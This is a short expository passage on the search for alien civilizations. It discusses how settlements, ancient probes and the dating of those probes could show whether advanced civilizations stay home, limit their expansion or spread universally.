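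Even if a civilization were long-lived and used little energy, astronomers would not know whether it could leave. Settlements on a second planet in the same system would show that it had mastered spaceflight. If neighbouring stars showed no trace of it, astronomers would have a strong candidate for a civilization that chooses to stay at home. To refute the universal expansion thesis, they would also need evidence that its ability to leave dated back something like 300 million years, and an atmosphere alone could hardly provide that evidence.

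Astronomers could also find evidence in the solar system, such as an old probe like the unnoticed one Freitas imagined. Damage from cosmic rays and tiny meteorites might reveal how long it had been here. If it had never copied itself, we would know that somebody had crossed interstellar space without filling the solar system with machines. If its makers left it here as a lasting outpost, it would support the hypothesis that they limited their expansion rather than refusing to leave home at all.

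A single probe could also be the relic of a civilization that died soon after launching it. Several probes from the same makers would be more informative, especially if they had arrived 100 million years apart. The makers or their successors would then have been able to reach us throughout that time but would not have settled here.
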